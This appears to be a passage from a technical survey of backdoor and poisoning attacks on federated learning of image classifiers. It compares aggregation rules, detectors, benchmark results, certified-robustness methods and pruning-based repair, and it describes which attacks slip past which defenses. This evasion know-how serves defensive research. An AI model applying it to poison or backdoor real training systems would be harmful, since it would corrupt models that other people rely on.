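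Honest clients with rare classes can trigger false alarms too. BaFFLe tests only whether a change is unusual, so if clients with a rare class join a round and the model suddenly learns to recognise it, the drop in errors could look like an attack. Large changes are also normal early in training, so Andreina and colleagues waited at least 500 rounds before turning BaFFLe on. FLShield lets validators skip classes for which they have too few examples and estimates the missing scores from other reports. When only one validator holds a class, most of the scores for that class are estimates.

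Even when BaFFLe correctly rejects a round, it discards the honest updates along with the malicious ones. In the *BackFed* set-up, with 10 malicious clients out of 100 and ten sampled per round, the server would lose about two-thirds of its rounds if malicious clients attacked at every opportunity and BaFFLe always caught them. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from identifying which clients to ban. CrowdGuard and FLShield can keep the honest updates from such a round, but only because they examine the clients' contributions before combining them.

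## How the defenses compare under the same conditions

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own defense on a network, data split and attack they chose themselves. These choices can change the results greatly. Across three studies, the attack success rate (ASR) against FLTrust on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2% to 85%. Two benchmarks instead run many attacks and defenses in one framework. *BackFed*, by Dao and colleagues, covers only backdoors and is listed for 2026 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. FLPoison, presented by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, also covers attacks that damage the whole model.

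### A common test on CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues start from a ResNet-18 that honest clients have trained for 2,000 rounds to 74.0% clean accuracy. Before each attack, they train for another 300 rounds with the defense being tested, since a rule such as clipping changes the size of later updates. The attack lasts 300 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server samples ten clients at random each round. The server holds no clean data, which rules out defenses such as FLTrust.

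The table gives results from the first version of the paper, published in 2025. The first ASR column shows the average over the last 30 rounds of an attack with a fixed patch. The next column shows how many rounds the ASR stayed above 50% after the attack ended. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained from scratch with each rule and no attackers.

| Rule | ASR, many rounds | Rounds above 50% afterwards | ASR, one scaled injection | Clean accuracy, no attack |
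|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 263 | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 127 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 70 | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 97 | 0.0% | 27.9% |

The paper lists these accuracy figures under a FEMNIST heading, but they probably describe CIFAR-10, because plain averaging is within a percentage point of the CIFAR-10 starting model and FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what random guessing achieves with ten classes.

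No rule does well in every column. Norm clipping stops the scaled injection with little harm to the model but hardly slows the patient attacker. RLR has low ASRs in both tests but produces a nearly useless model when trained from scratch. Its ASR reached 100% during the long attack before falling to 11.3%. Such swings may come from an unstable model, because a model that puts every image in the same class has an ASR of either 100% or 0%.

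### Why Krum and trimmed mean trade places

Trimmed mean removes most of a scaled update's values because they are extreme. In the long attack, the malicious clients poison only a small part of their data and don't scale their updates, so most of their values lie within the honest range and are less likely to be trimmed.

Krum gives the opposite results. Dao and colleagues suggest that scaled malicious updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, which biases Krum towards them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With ten updates and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two honest updates, 100 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0 between two malicious ones. If two of the ten updates are malicious, each malicious update scores 600 and each honest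 one scores 7. A malicious update would get the lower score, and so be chosen, only if at least five of the ten were malicious, and with that many attackers trimmed mean should have failed too.

One reason Krum failed on the single injection may be that it applies the update it selects in full, whereas averaging divides each update by ten. One wrong choice can therefore install a complete backdoor. In the long attack, Krum selected honest updates often enough to overwrite its mistakes, and the ASR never rose above 20.2%. Krum doesn't fail on a single injection with every dataset, since the same test on FEMNIST gave an ASR of 0.6%.

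Dao and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that Krum is reliable against attacks over many rounds. Edge-case backdoors had an attack success rate of 32.5% against Krum on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the rate was 96.5% against Krum and 91.6% against plain averaging.

### Why a robust rule can do worse than averaging

The subtlety of the malicious updates explains why trimmed mean and the geometric median don't help, but not why these rules raised the ASR by more than 20 points. They probably did so because they reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data, which leaves malicious clients with a larger share. If trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of ten values, a malicious value that remains counts for an eighth of the result instead of a tenth. The dropped values may also come from honest clients whose data would have counteracted the backdoor.

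The ranking also depends on when the tester measures the ASR. At the end of the attack, trimmed mean had a much higher ASR than averaging. But with clean training, its ASR fell below 50% within 20 rounds, while the ASR under averaging stayed above 50% for 263 rounds. An operator would therefore prefer averaging when releasing the model during an attack, but trimmed mean when another month of clean training is possible.

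The server learning rate has a similar effect. Dao and colleagues found that with a high rate under plain averaging, the backdoor formed quickly but also faded quickly once the attack stopped. A rate of 0.1 slowed both processes. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

### What the detectors caught

Dao and colleagues measured each detector's precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates it rejected. They calculated both only for rounds with at least one attacker. The table gives results for five of the six detectors under the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10. The false alarms in the table come from rounds without attackers.

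| Detector | Precision | Recall | ASR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 25.6% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 99.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

FLAME did worse than random rejection. Rounds with at least one attacker average about 1.5 malicious clients out of ten, so rejecting clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision and recall imply that it rejected about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest. That would raise the malicious share of the remaining updates from about 15% to 23%, which may be why the ASR was higher with FLAME than with no defense.

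In the FedSurrogate tests, by contrast, FLAME caught 99.8% of malicious clients on CIFAR-10 with the same Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. In those tests, every client took part in every round and the attackers did extra training. FLAME's success there doesn't carry over to settings with random client sampling and lighter poisoning.

BackdoorIndicator's recall is also misleading, because it flagged nearly every client, including 99.1% of clients in rounds without an attack. FLDetector's precision and recall were the same for all five attacks. These results are consistent with a single decision to ban five clients, two of them malicious, so they may be weak evidence of how FLDetector responds to different backdoors.

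Multi-Krum had the best results, but Dao and colleagues gave it information that a real server wouldn't have. In each round, they set it to reject exactly as many clients as were malicious in that round's sample. This guarantees that precision equals recall and that there are no false alarms when nobody is attacking. A real server would have to choose one number in advance, although the true number varies from round to round.

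Even with this help, Multi-Krum allowed an ASR of 35.4% for edge-case backdoors, although the paper's text reports it as below 20%. Switching the dataset from CIFAR-10 to FEMNIST reversed the order of Multi-Krum and DeepSight. Multi-Krum's recall for the fixed patch fell to 26.3%, while DeepSight's rose from a tenth to 93.7%, with a precision of 58.1%.

### How much of an optimized backdoor comes from poisoning?

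IBA, which trains a trigger generator against the current model, reached an ASR of 100% under every aggregation rule tested on CIFAR-10 except RLR, where it reached 60.8%. A3FL, the other attack with an optimized trigger, reached 96.9% under plain averaging and 31.9% under Krum. Dao and colleagues conclude that no existing defense reliably stops such attacks.

The detection results suggest that missed malicious updates aren't the main problem. In the IBA attack, Multi-Krum rejected 81.8% of the malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.3%, but the ASR was still 100% against both. An optimized trigger can have an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, so much of IBA's success may come from weaknesses the model already had. A tester could measure what the malicious updates add by optimizing the same generator for equally long against an unpoisoned model and comparing the two ASRs.

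Small grayscale images leave less room to optimize a trigger. On FEMNIST, A3FL's ASR under averaging was 60.1%, slightly below the fixed patch's 65.2%, though IBA still reached 97.6%.

### Attacks that need favourable conditions

Several attacks also did worse than their original papers reported. Under random sampling on CIFAR-10, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) had an ASR of 37.8%, versus 58.2% for a complete patch with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, it barely worked. The original experiments had all the attackers join the same rounds, and when Dao and colleagues recreated those conditions, DBA became stronger and more durable. But forcing the attackers to participate can also increase the number of malicious updates, and Lian and colleagues later separated this effect from the effect of splitting the trigger.

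Neurotoxin and Chameleon, the two attacks designed to make backdoors last longer, worked better when the malicious clients shared a training set. When their data differs, each malicious client avoids different parameters or learns different features. Their updates then overlap more with the parameters that honest clients change, so honest training can erase the backdoor more easily.

Part of the gap between published and reproduced results comes from programming errors. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code of published attacks and found that several contained semantic bugs that inflated the reported performance. Code with such a bug runs normally but calculates something other than what was intended. For example, if a program included images from the target class when calculating the ASR on CIFAR-10, a clean model that recognises 90% of birds would have an ASR of at least 9% for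 the target "bird", even if the trigger had no effect. Other researchers often reuse official code for their baselines, so these errors can spread to later papers.

Dao and colleagues also found that most of the attacks need far more training time and computation than honest training. A deadline for updates might therefore exclude many attackers, but it could also exclude slow honest clients, the same risk as when the server uses a deadline against RING.

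### What FLPoison adds

FLPoison is much broader. Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined 15 attacks, 17 defenses, two image datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, which gives 2,040 settings. Only six of the attacks plant backdoors. Eight try to damage the model in general, and one trains on wrong labels.

Every client, including the attackers, takes part in every round. These conditions favoured DBA in the *BackFed* tests. They also help any defense that needs to know the number of malicious clients, since that number never changes.

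As in *BackFed*, the dataset changed the ranking. Among attacks on overall accuracy, *A Little Is Enough* was one of the strongest on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, two of the simplest attacks, sending random noise and reversing the direction of the update, were among the strongest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also report that model replacement has many settings to tune and generalises poorly, while plain patches, DBA and edge-case backdoors need little tuning. A benchmark that uses the same model replacement settings throughout could therefore understate how effective the attack is when carefully tuned.

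The review also helps explain why robust aggregation rules work less well than expected against backdoors. Krum, the median and trimmed mean were designed for clients that send one gradient per round, but most backdoor attacks target systems in which clients train locally for longer. Tests of these rules against backdoors therefore usually fall outside the setting they were designed for.

### How many malicious clients are realistic?

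In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that papers on poisoning assume far too many malicious clients, typically 20–50% for attacks on overall accuracy. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who control the training code.

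Their reasoning is mainly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent or build a network of hacked devices. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and could earn more by using the same access for bank fraud or password theft. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, and no defense run by the server could withstand that.

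At these lower shares, simple defenses did well. With 1% malicious clients, attacks on norm clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% malicious clients, the attack reduced accuracy by less than five points under norm clipping and had no effect under the other two rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that rules that require more computation may be unnecessary in production.

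The results for plain averaging are less certain. For FEMNIST with 0.01% malicious clients, the paper's introduction gives a drop in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section gives a drop of about two points. The measure can also understate the damage, because it compares the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If the server first selected a malicious phone after that peak, the measured damage would be zero even if the attack then made the model useless.

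More importantly, the experiments don't include backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on overall accuracy because these affect every user and because an operator without a reliable benchmark may not notice a loss of a few points. A backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether norm clipping stops it. In the *BackFed* test, with 10% malicious clients, clipping reduced the attack success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

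The argument about cost applies to backdoors, but it assumes that the operator already blocks fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* later priced a fake client at $1, so an attacker could afford a large share of clients wherever enrolment is open. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) gives another reason why earlier work may have overstated the danger: many attacks assume detailed knowledge of honest updates or of the server's aggregation rule.

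Small and medium-sized systems are a harder case. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to control the training code at banks or hospitals, because these clients are under contract and professionals maintain their software. But a single compromised member would make up a large share of a small consortium.

*BackFed* doesn't closely match deployment on phones or in a consortium. Its 3,000 client updates during the CIFAR-10 attack include about 300 malicious ones. Under the limits Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for phones, the same number of updates would include about three from data poisoners, or most likely none from attackers who control the training code. In a consortium, a malicious member would usually contribute to every round.

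## Certified robustness against a bounded number of malicious clients

In the benchmarks, defenses that had worked in one setting often failed when the attack or dataset changed. Certified defenses are meant to avoid this problem. A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a particular input can't change while the attack stays within a stated bound, such as 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. The strongest certificates cover every attack within the bound, including ones nobody has invented yet.

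### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate concerns the label the model gives one input $x$, unlike the convergence proofs for robust aggregation rules. The certified security level $m^*(x)$ is the largest number of malicious clients for which that label is guaranteed to be the same as if every client had been honest. It varies between inputs because the model's confidence varies.

Certified accuracy summarises these levels over a test set. For $m$ malicious clients, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified level of at least $m$:

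$$\mathrm{CA}(m) = \Pr\left[\, f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ m^*(x) \geq m \,\right]$$

Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, and 70 of those 95 have a certified level of 20 or more. Its certified accuracy at 20 malicious clients is 70%, which means its real accuracy on these images under attack by 20 clients is at least 70%.

The guarantee also applies to inputs that contain a trigger. If a model trained only by honest clients would classify an image of a car with a white patch as a car, and the image's certified level is 20, then 20 malicious clients can't change the prediction to "bird". But a certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. If an optimized trigger already fools the clean model, a certificate would only show that malicious clients didn't cause the wrong label.

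### Voting over random groups of clients

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) obtain a certificate by training many global models instead of one. There are $n$ clients in total, of which $m$ are malicious.

1. The server draws a random group of $k$ clients and trains a global model with that group alone, using any federated algorithm.
2. It repeats this for many groups.
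3. To classify an input, it runs all the models and returns the label with the most votes.

A malicious client can affect only the models trained by groups that include it. The proof assumes that all of these models are compromised and does not bound the damage to any of them.

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{n-m}{k}$ of them contain only honest clients. The share with at least one malicious client is therefore

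$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Let $p_y$ be the share of votes for the winning label when all clients are honest, and $p_z$ the share for the runner-up. In the worst case, every affected model had voted for $y$ and now votes for $z$. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by twice the affected share. The label is safe if

$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

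With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, 20 malicious clients appear in 18.4% of the groups, so the winning label must lead by more than 0.37 of the vote. With 50 malicious clients, the required lead is about 0.81. With 67, it exceeds 1, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Cao, Jia and Gong proved that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the training algorithm.

The server can't train a model for every possible group, since 100 clients can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Instead, it trains models for a random sample of groups and computes lower confidence bounds on the vote shares. In the experiments, the chance that any test image received too high a certified level was at most 0.1%.

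On MNIST with non-IID data and 500 models, each trained on a group of ten clients, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. It fell to zero with 61 because of the confidence bound. Even if all 500 models predict the same label, the bound establishes only that about 96.8% of all possible models would. This gives the label a lead of 0.937, which is just enough to certify the prediction against 60 malicious clients but not 61.

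A dataset of phone sensor readings from 30 people has 435 possible groups of two. A model was trained on each group, so the certificate for this dataset involves no estimation. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients.

The guarantee requires extra training from clients. On MNIST, each client took part in five models on average, and each model took as many rounds as the single global model. In the sensor experiment, each person's phone trained 29 models. Plain averaging was also more accurate when there were no attackers, because it learned from every client at once. Larger groups reduce this gap but are more likely to include a malicious client, so certified accuracy falls faster as $m$ grows.

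The certificate strictly applies to the vote over all possible groups, which the sampled models only estimate. An attacker who learned the group lists before choosing which clients to compromise could pick those in unusually many groups. The server should therefore draw the groups at random and keep them secret until the attacker can no longer choose which clients to compromise.

### Disjoint groups and their cost

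*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version that puts each client in exactly one of $G$ groups. The server assigns the group by hashing the client's user ID, which the client can't change after registration. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote as before.

Now $m$ malicious clients can affect at most $m$ models. If $n_y$ models vote for the winner and $n_z$ for the runner-up, the certified level is

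$$m^*(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \mathbb{1}[z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The last term deals with ties, which the server breaks in favour of the lower-numbered label. Suppose 400 of 500 models classify an image as a 7 and 60 classify it as a 1. The certified level is 169, because switching 169 votes from 7 to 1 still leaves 7 ahead by 231 to 229. One more switch would produce a tie, and the server would choose 1.

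This calculation needs no random sampling, so it has no sampling error. It also works in reverse, which is useful because an operator sees only the votes from the actual training run, which attackers may already have influenced. If the winner leads by more than $2m$ votes and at most $m$ clients are malicious, the result would have been the same had those clients behaved honestly.

The table shows the lead needed to certify a prediction, as a share of all votes. The figures for random groups assume that the server knows the exact vote shares.

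| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Random groups of 10 | Random groups of 2 | 500 disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | Impossible | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 250 | Impossible | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement over groups of ten comes from making the groups smaller. Random groups of two can tolerate slightly more malicious clients than disjoint groups of two, because some random groups contain two malicious clients and the attacker gains nothing from the second.

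With 500 disjoint groups and 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81%. That figure seems to be for IID data. On a non-IID split, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients levelled off at 74%.

Training the group models can take each client the same number of rounds as ordinary training. A single global model needed about 1,000 rounds to converge, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each, so the average client joined 100 rounds. The group models converged in fewer than 100 rounds with every member taking part. When both methods used 100 rounds per client, certified accuracy on the non-IID split was 73%, one percentage point below its maximum.

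Prediction takes more storage and computation because the operator has to store 500 models and run all of them each time. If one model takes up 10 MB, the set takes up 5 GB, which is a lot for a keyboard app that makes predictions on the phone. Cao, Zhang and colleagues consider this manageable because compression can shrink the models and they can run in parallel.

The groups also have very little data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so two clients out of 1,000 hold about 120 between them. That can be enough for digits but not for harder tasks. Hashing also makes the groups uneven. If it assigns 1,000 clients to 500 groups at random, about 13% of the groups will have no clients, so their models' votes will be useless.

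Using fewer groups gives each one more data but lowers the highest possible certified level. In a CIFAR-10 test, 100 clients were divided into 20 groups, so even a unanimous vote could cover at most ten malicious clients. Random groups certified nothing in that test, because the confidence bound from a unanimous vote of only 20 models shows that at least about 45% of all possible models would give that label, which isn't a majority.

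*FLCert* also tests ordinary attacks on MNIST with 200 groups. A single global model usually had a similar or lower ASR than the voting system when few or no clients were malicious, but voting did better when there were more attackers. A certificate therefore doesn't imply better results against the attacks people use in practice, especially when few clients are malicious.

Disjoint groups are hard to use when there are very many or very few clients. To certify a prediction against $m$ malicious clients, the server needs at least $2m$ groups, with one model per group. If 0.1% of ten million phones are malicious, it needs at least 20,000 models. In a consortium of five hospitals with one malicious member, three groups might be enough, but each would contain only one or two hospitals, which would lose much of the benefit of collaborating.

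Random groups suit phones better, because the required lead depends mainly on the share of malicious clients. With groups of 100 phones and 0.1% of clients malicious, the required lead is only 0.19. But 500 such groups would include at most 50,000 of the ten million phones, so the system would leave most of its data unused.

*CARVY-FL* (2026) keeps the disjoint groups and the vote but assigns clients by anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients together so that the groups resemble each other. Groups with a similar mix of data should produce models that agree more often, which would widen the lead. The assignment must also prevent a malicious client from influencing who joins the other groups, as hashing does. If a client could do so by misreporting its data, it might affect more than one model, and the simple count behind the certificate would no longer hold.

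### CRFL: limiting how far a poisoned run can drift

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) train only one global model. They bound how much it could differ from the model the same clients would have produced without the attack, and add noise so that small differences don't change its predictions.

1. After averaging the updates in round $t$, the server clips the whole global model, not the individual updates, to length $\rho_t$.
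2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients. In the final round, it clips without adding noise.
3. Before the model goes into use, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of it.
4. The copies vote on each input. If the winner's lead is too small to be statistically reliable, the system gives no answer.

The proof compares the real run with a hypothetical run without poisoned data. In the attack round, poisoned data shifts the global model by a limited amount. Adding noise to both models then makes the possible outcomes of the two runs overlap. In later rounds, all clients train on clean data in both runs, and each round of clipping and noise can only bring the two sets of outcomes closer together.

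Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the remaining difference between the two distributions of models. For $m$ identical attackers among $n$ equally weighted clients, the bound is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{m\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta_c\,r\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{n}\right)^2 \prod_{t > t_{\text{adv}}} \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right) - 1\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which attackers scale their updates, $\tau$ the number of local training steps, $\eta_c$ the clients' learning rate and $r$ the poisoned share of each batch. $L$ limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the gradient, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change to each poisoned example. $\sigma$ is the noise level in the attack round, $t_{\text{adv}}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

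If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels, the prediction can't change while

$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq -\log\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{q_A} - \sqrt{q_B}\right)^2\right)$$

Combining the two formulas gives the largest permitted $\lVert\delta\rVert$, called the certified radius. It measures how much the attackers may alter each poisoned example when the number of attackers and their other settings are fixed. Certified accuracy in *CRFL* is the share of inputs classified correctly and certified up to a given radius, so it can't be compared with the figures from voting over groups of clients.

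With the paper's MNIST settings and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is about 1.3. In these settings, one of 20 clients attacks in round 10, trains for 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with 5% poisoned data, and scales its update by ten. The clipping length is 3, the noise has standard deviation 0.01, and $L$ is about 4.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and turning four white is a change of size 2. The certificate would cover the faint pattern of size 0.1 used in the experiments but not a small, fully white patch. With four attackers, the radius would fall to about 0.3.

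The clean rounds after the attack add almost nothing to this certificate. At these settings $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ is above 300, so each factor of the product in the bound is so close to 1 that no realistic number of rounds would make a difference. In theory, the product shrinks towards zero over many rounds, and Xie, Chen and colleagues instead attribute its failure to do so to numerical precision. A smaller $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ would help the certificate, but it requires more noise or tighter clipping, both of which can hurt accuracy.

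The guarantee depends on much stronger assumptions than the voting certificates:

- All attackers poison their data in the same single round and train honestly in every other round.
- They follow the assumed procedure, with known limits on the scaling factor, the number of local steps and the poisoned share of each batch.
- The loss is convex and smooth, which rules out ordinary neural networks.
- The server follows the training and voting procedures correctly.

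The experiments use logistic regression on loan records, MNIST and EMNIST. The results appear only as charts, so exact certified accuracies can't be compared. More training noise gives a larger certified radius but lower accuracy, while voting over noisy copies reduces accuracy only slightly by itself. Training takes about as much computation as ordinary federated averaging, but each prediction requires a vote among 1,000 noisy copies.

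The theorem counts changes to both the image and its label, but the formula for $L$ used in the experiments assumes that the label stays the same. The calculated radii therefore don't account for the relabelling that normally makes a backdoor work.

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that a related method achieved 76.1% certified accuracy with 20 clients and three attackers, compared with 68.8% for CRFL. It lists a radius of 4.54 for its method and 0.15 for CRFL, but also gives CRFL and several other methods negative radii in some settings. A distance can't be negative, so these radii may not be directly comparable with those in the original paper.

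### Certificates from differential privacy

Client-level differential privacy limits how much one client's data can change the distribution of trained models, so it also limits what a malicious client can do. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) turn this limit into a certificate in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. The server clips the updates and adds the noise, so the guarantee holds even if malicious clients scale their updates or ignore the training code.

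Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its top label over all the randomness in training, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. If one client becomes malicious, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy ensures that

$$F_A' \geq e^{-\varepsilon}(F_A - \delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_B' \leq e^{\varepsilon} F_B + \delta$$

The label is safe if the lower limit for $F_A'$ is above the upper limit for $F_B'$, which gives

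$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon} F_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

For several malicious clients, the privacy guarantee weakens with each one. The prediction is certified for every $m$ smaller than

$$M = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \log \frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \delta}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.63$, $\delta = 0.0029$, and the average confidences are 0.99 and 0.01. Then $M$ is 3.4, so the certificate covers three malicious clients. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, $M$ falls to 1.7, and the certificate covers only one.

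Stronger privacy doesn't always improve certified robustness. A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises $M$ if the model's confidences stay the same, but the extra noise usually lowers them. The best $\varepsilon$ depends on the task. The largest number of malicious clients that could be certified was smaller on non-IID data than on IID data.

In the main MNIST experiment, the model only distinguished zeros from ones. With 200 clients and $\varepsilon = 0.63$, clean accuracy was 97%, and the certificate covered at most about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total. This is a modest result for such an easy task. The best privacy settings for the other two tasks were stricter, with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds on CIFAR-10 and about 0.22 for classifying tweet sentiment.

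These values are far below those that reduced the ASR in the tests by Naseri and colleagues. At $\varepsilon = 3$, with the same $\delta$ and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, $M$ is about 0.8, so there is no guarantee against even one malicious client. The protection observed at that setting is evidence only about the attacks tested.

The confidences are averages over many possible training runs, and no formula can calculate them for a neural network. Xie, Li and colleagues estimated them by training 1,000 models. This takes a lot of computation and weakens the privacy guarantee, because every run learns from the same private data. Under the basic rule for combining privacy losses, 1,000 models with $\varepsilon = 0.63$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of 630. An operator could release one model and keep the stated privacy, but the certificate applies to the average prediction, and a single model's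 prediction may differ from it.

The paper also guarantees a limit on the attacker's overall success, rather than protecting individual labels. Let $J$ be the model's expected loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's target label, when no clients are malicious. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Ignoring the small $\delta$, $m$ malicious clients can't reduce this loss below $e^{-m\varepsilon} J$. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, one client could reduce it by at most 47%, and three by at most 85%. Stronger privacy always improves this bound, because the bound doesn't require the model to stay accurate.

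A record-level version counts poisoned examples instead of malicious clients. It suits a few institutions that add noise during local training, but it assumes that attackers run the required privacy code and alter only their data.

### What attacks on certified systems reveal

An attack on a certified system can succeed without contradicting the certificate if it exceeds the stated bound or violates an assumption, for example when a client does not add the required privacy noise. An attack would refute the proof only if it changed a certified prediction while satisfying every condition.

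*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tests an attack called F3BA against CRFL. The attack succeeded when the certified radius was smaller than the trigger, a case that CRFL's proof does not cover. Increasing the noise until the radius covered the trigger in every round stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues criticize CRFL's assumptions. They point out that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes and needn't follow the assumed attack, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against a single malicious client. That score is right if the attacker may do anything, as their own method assumes, but CRFL was not presented as a defense against such an attacker. The RING attack from Li and colleagues similarly falls outside the record-level privacy certificate, since its clients don't add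 the required noise.

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) attacks FLCert on CIFAR-10 and reports an attack impact of 83% with 10% malicious clients and 87% with 20%. These figures don't show that FLCert's proof is wrong. In the original CIFAR-10 setup, with 100 clients and 20 groups, even a unanimous vote can certify an image against at most ten malicious clients. If the attack was run with a similar number of groups, its success at these levels is consistent with the theory. A counterexample would be a single image whose label changed even though its certified level was at least the number of malicious clients.

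## Removing a backdoor from the federated model

An operator may discover a backdoor only after training, for example when a detector has processed enough updates to flag a client. The server holds the poisoned model but not the data needed to correct it, and the operator may not know who planted the backdoor. Going back to an earlier copy of the model works only if the operator knows when the attack began. Retraining from scratch without the malicious clients is more dependable, but the operator has to know who they are, and every honest client has to repeat all its training.

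Repairs that take less computation depend on whether the server can identify the attacker. If it can, it can try to undo that client's contribution. Otherwise, it can look for parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary data.

### Pruning neurons that clean data don't use

Fine-pruning works because a backdoor often relies on neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, but the server needs clean data to find them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the clients find them instead:

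1. Each client runs its own data through the trained model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. It ranks the neurons from least to most active and sends the server only the ranking.
3. The server averages the rankings and prunes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set drops too far. A server without such a set can ask the clients to report their accuracy.
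4. Optionally, the clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy.
5. The server sets to zero every weight in the pruned layer that lies outside $\mu \pm c\,\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. It lowers $c$ until accuracy starts to suffer.

The last step targets backdoors that survive pruning. If only a few neurons support the attacker's label, their weights must be very large to overcome the many neurons that support the correct label.

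Neither pruning nor weight adjustment was reliable alone. When Wu and colleagues tested pruning on MNIST with 18 pairs of original and target digits, it brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% for only five. In many of the other cases, the backdoor seems to have used neurons that clean digits also needed. Adjusting the weights alone reduced the average ASR to 3.2% in a network with 24 convolutional neurons but failed in one with 70. The larger network may have had enough spare neurons to carry the backdoor without extreme weights.

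The table gives the average results for the full method. The ASR covers only triggered images from the one class the attacker wanted the model to misclassify.

| Dataset | Measure | Before repair | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ASR | 99.7% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| | Clean accuracy | 98.3% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ASR | 99.7% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| | Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
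| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 87.6% | 13.0% | 32.7% |
| | Clean accuracy | 72.4% | 71.0% | 71.5% |

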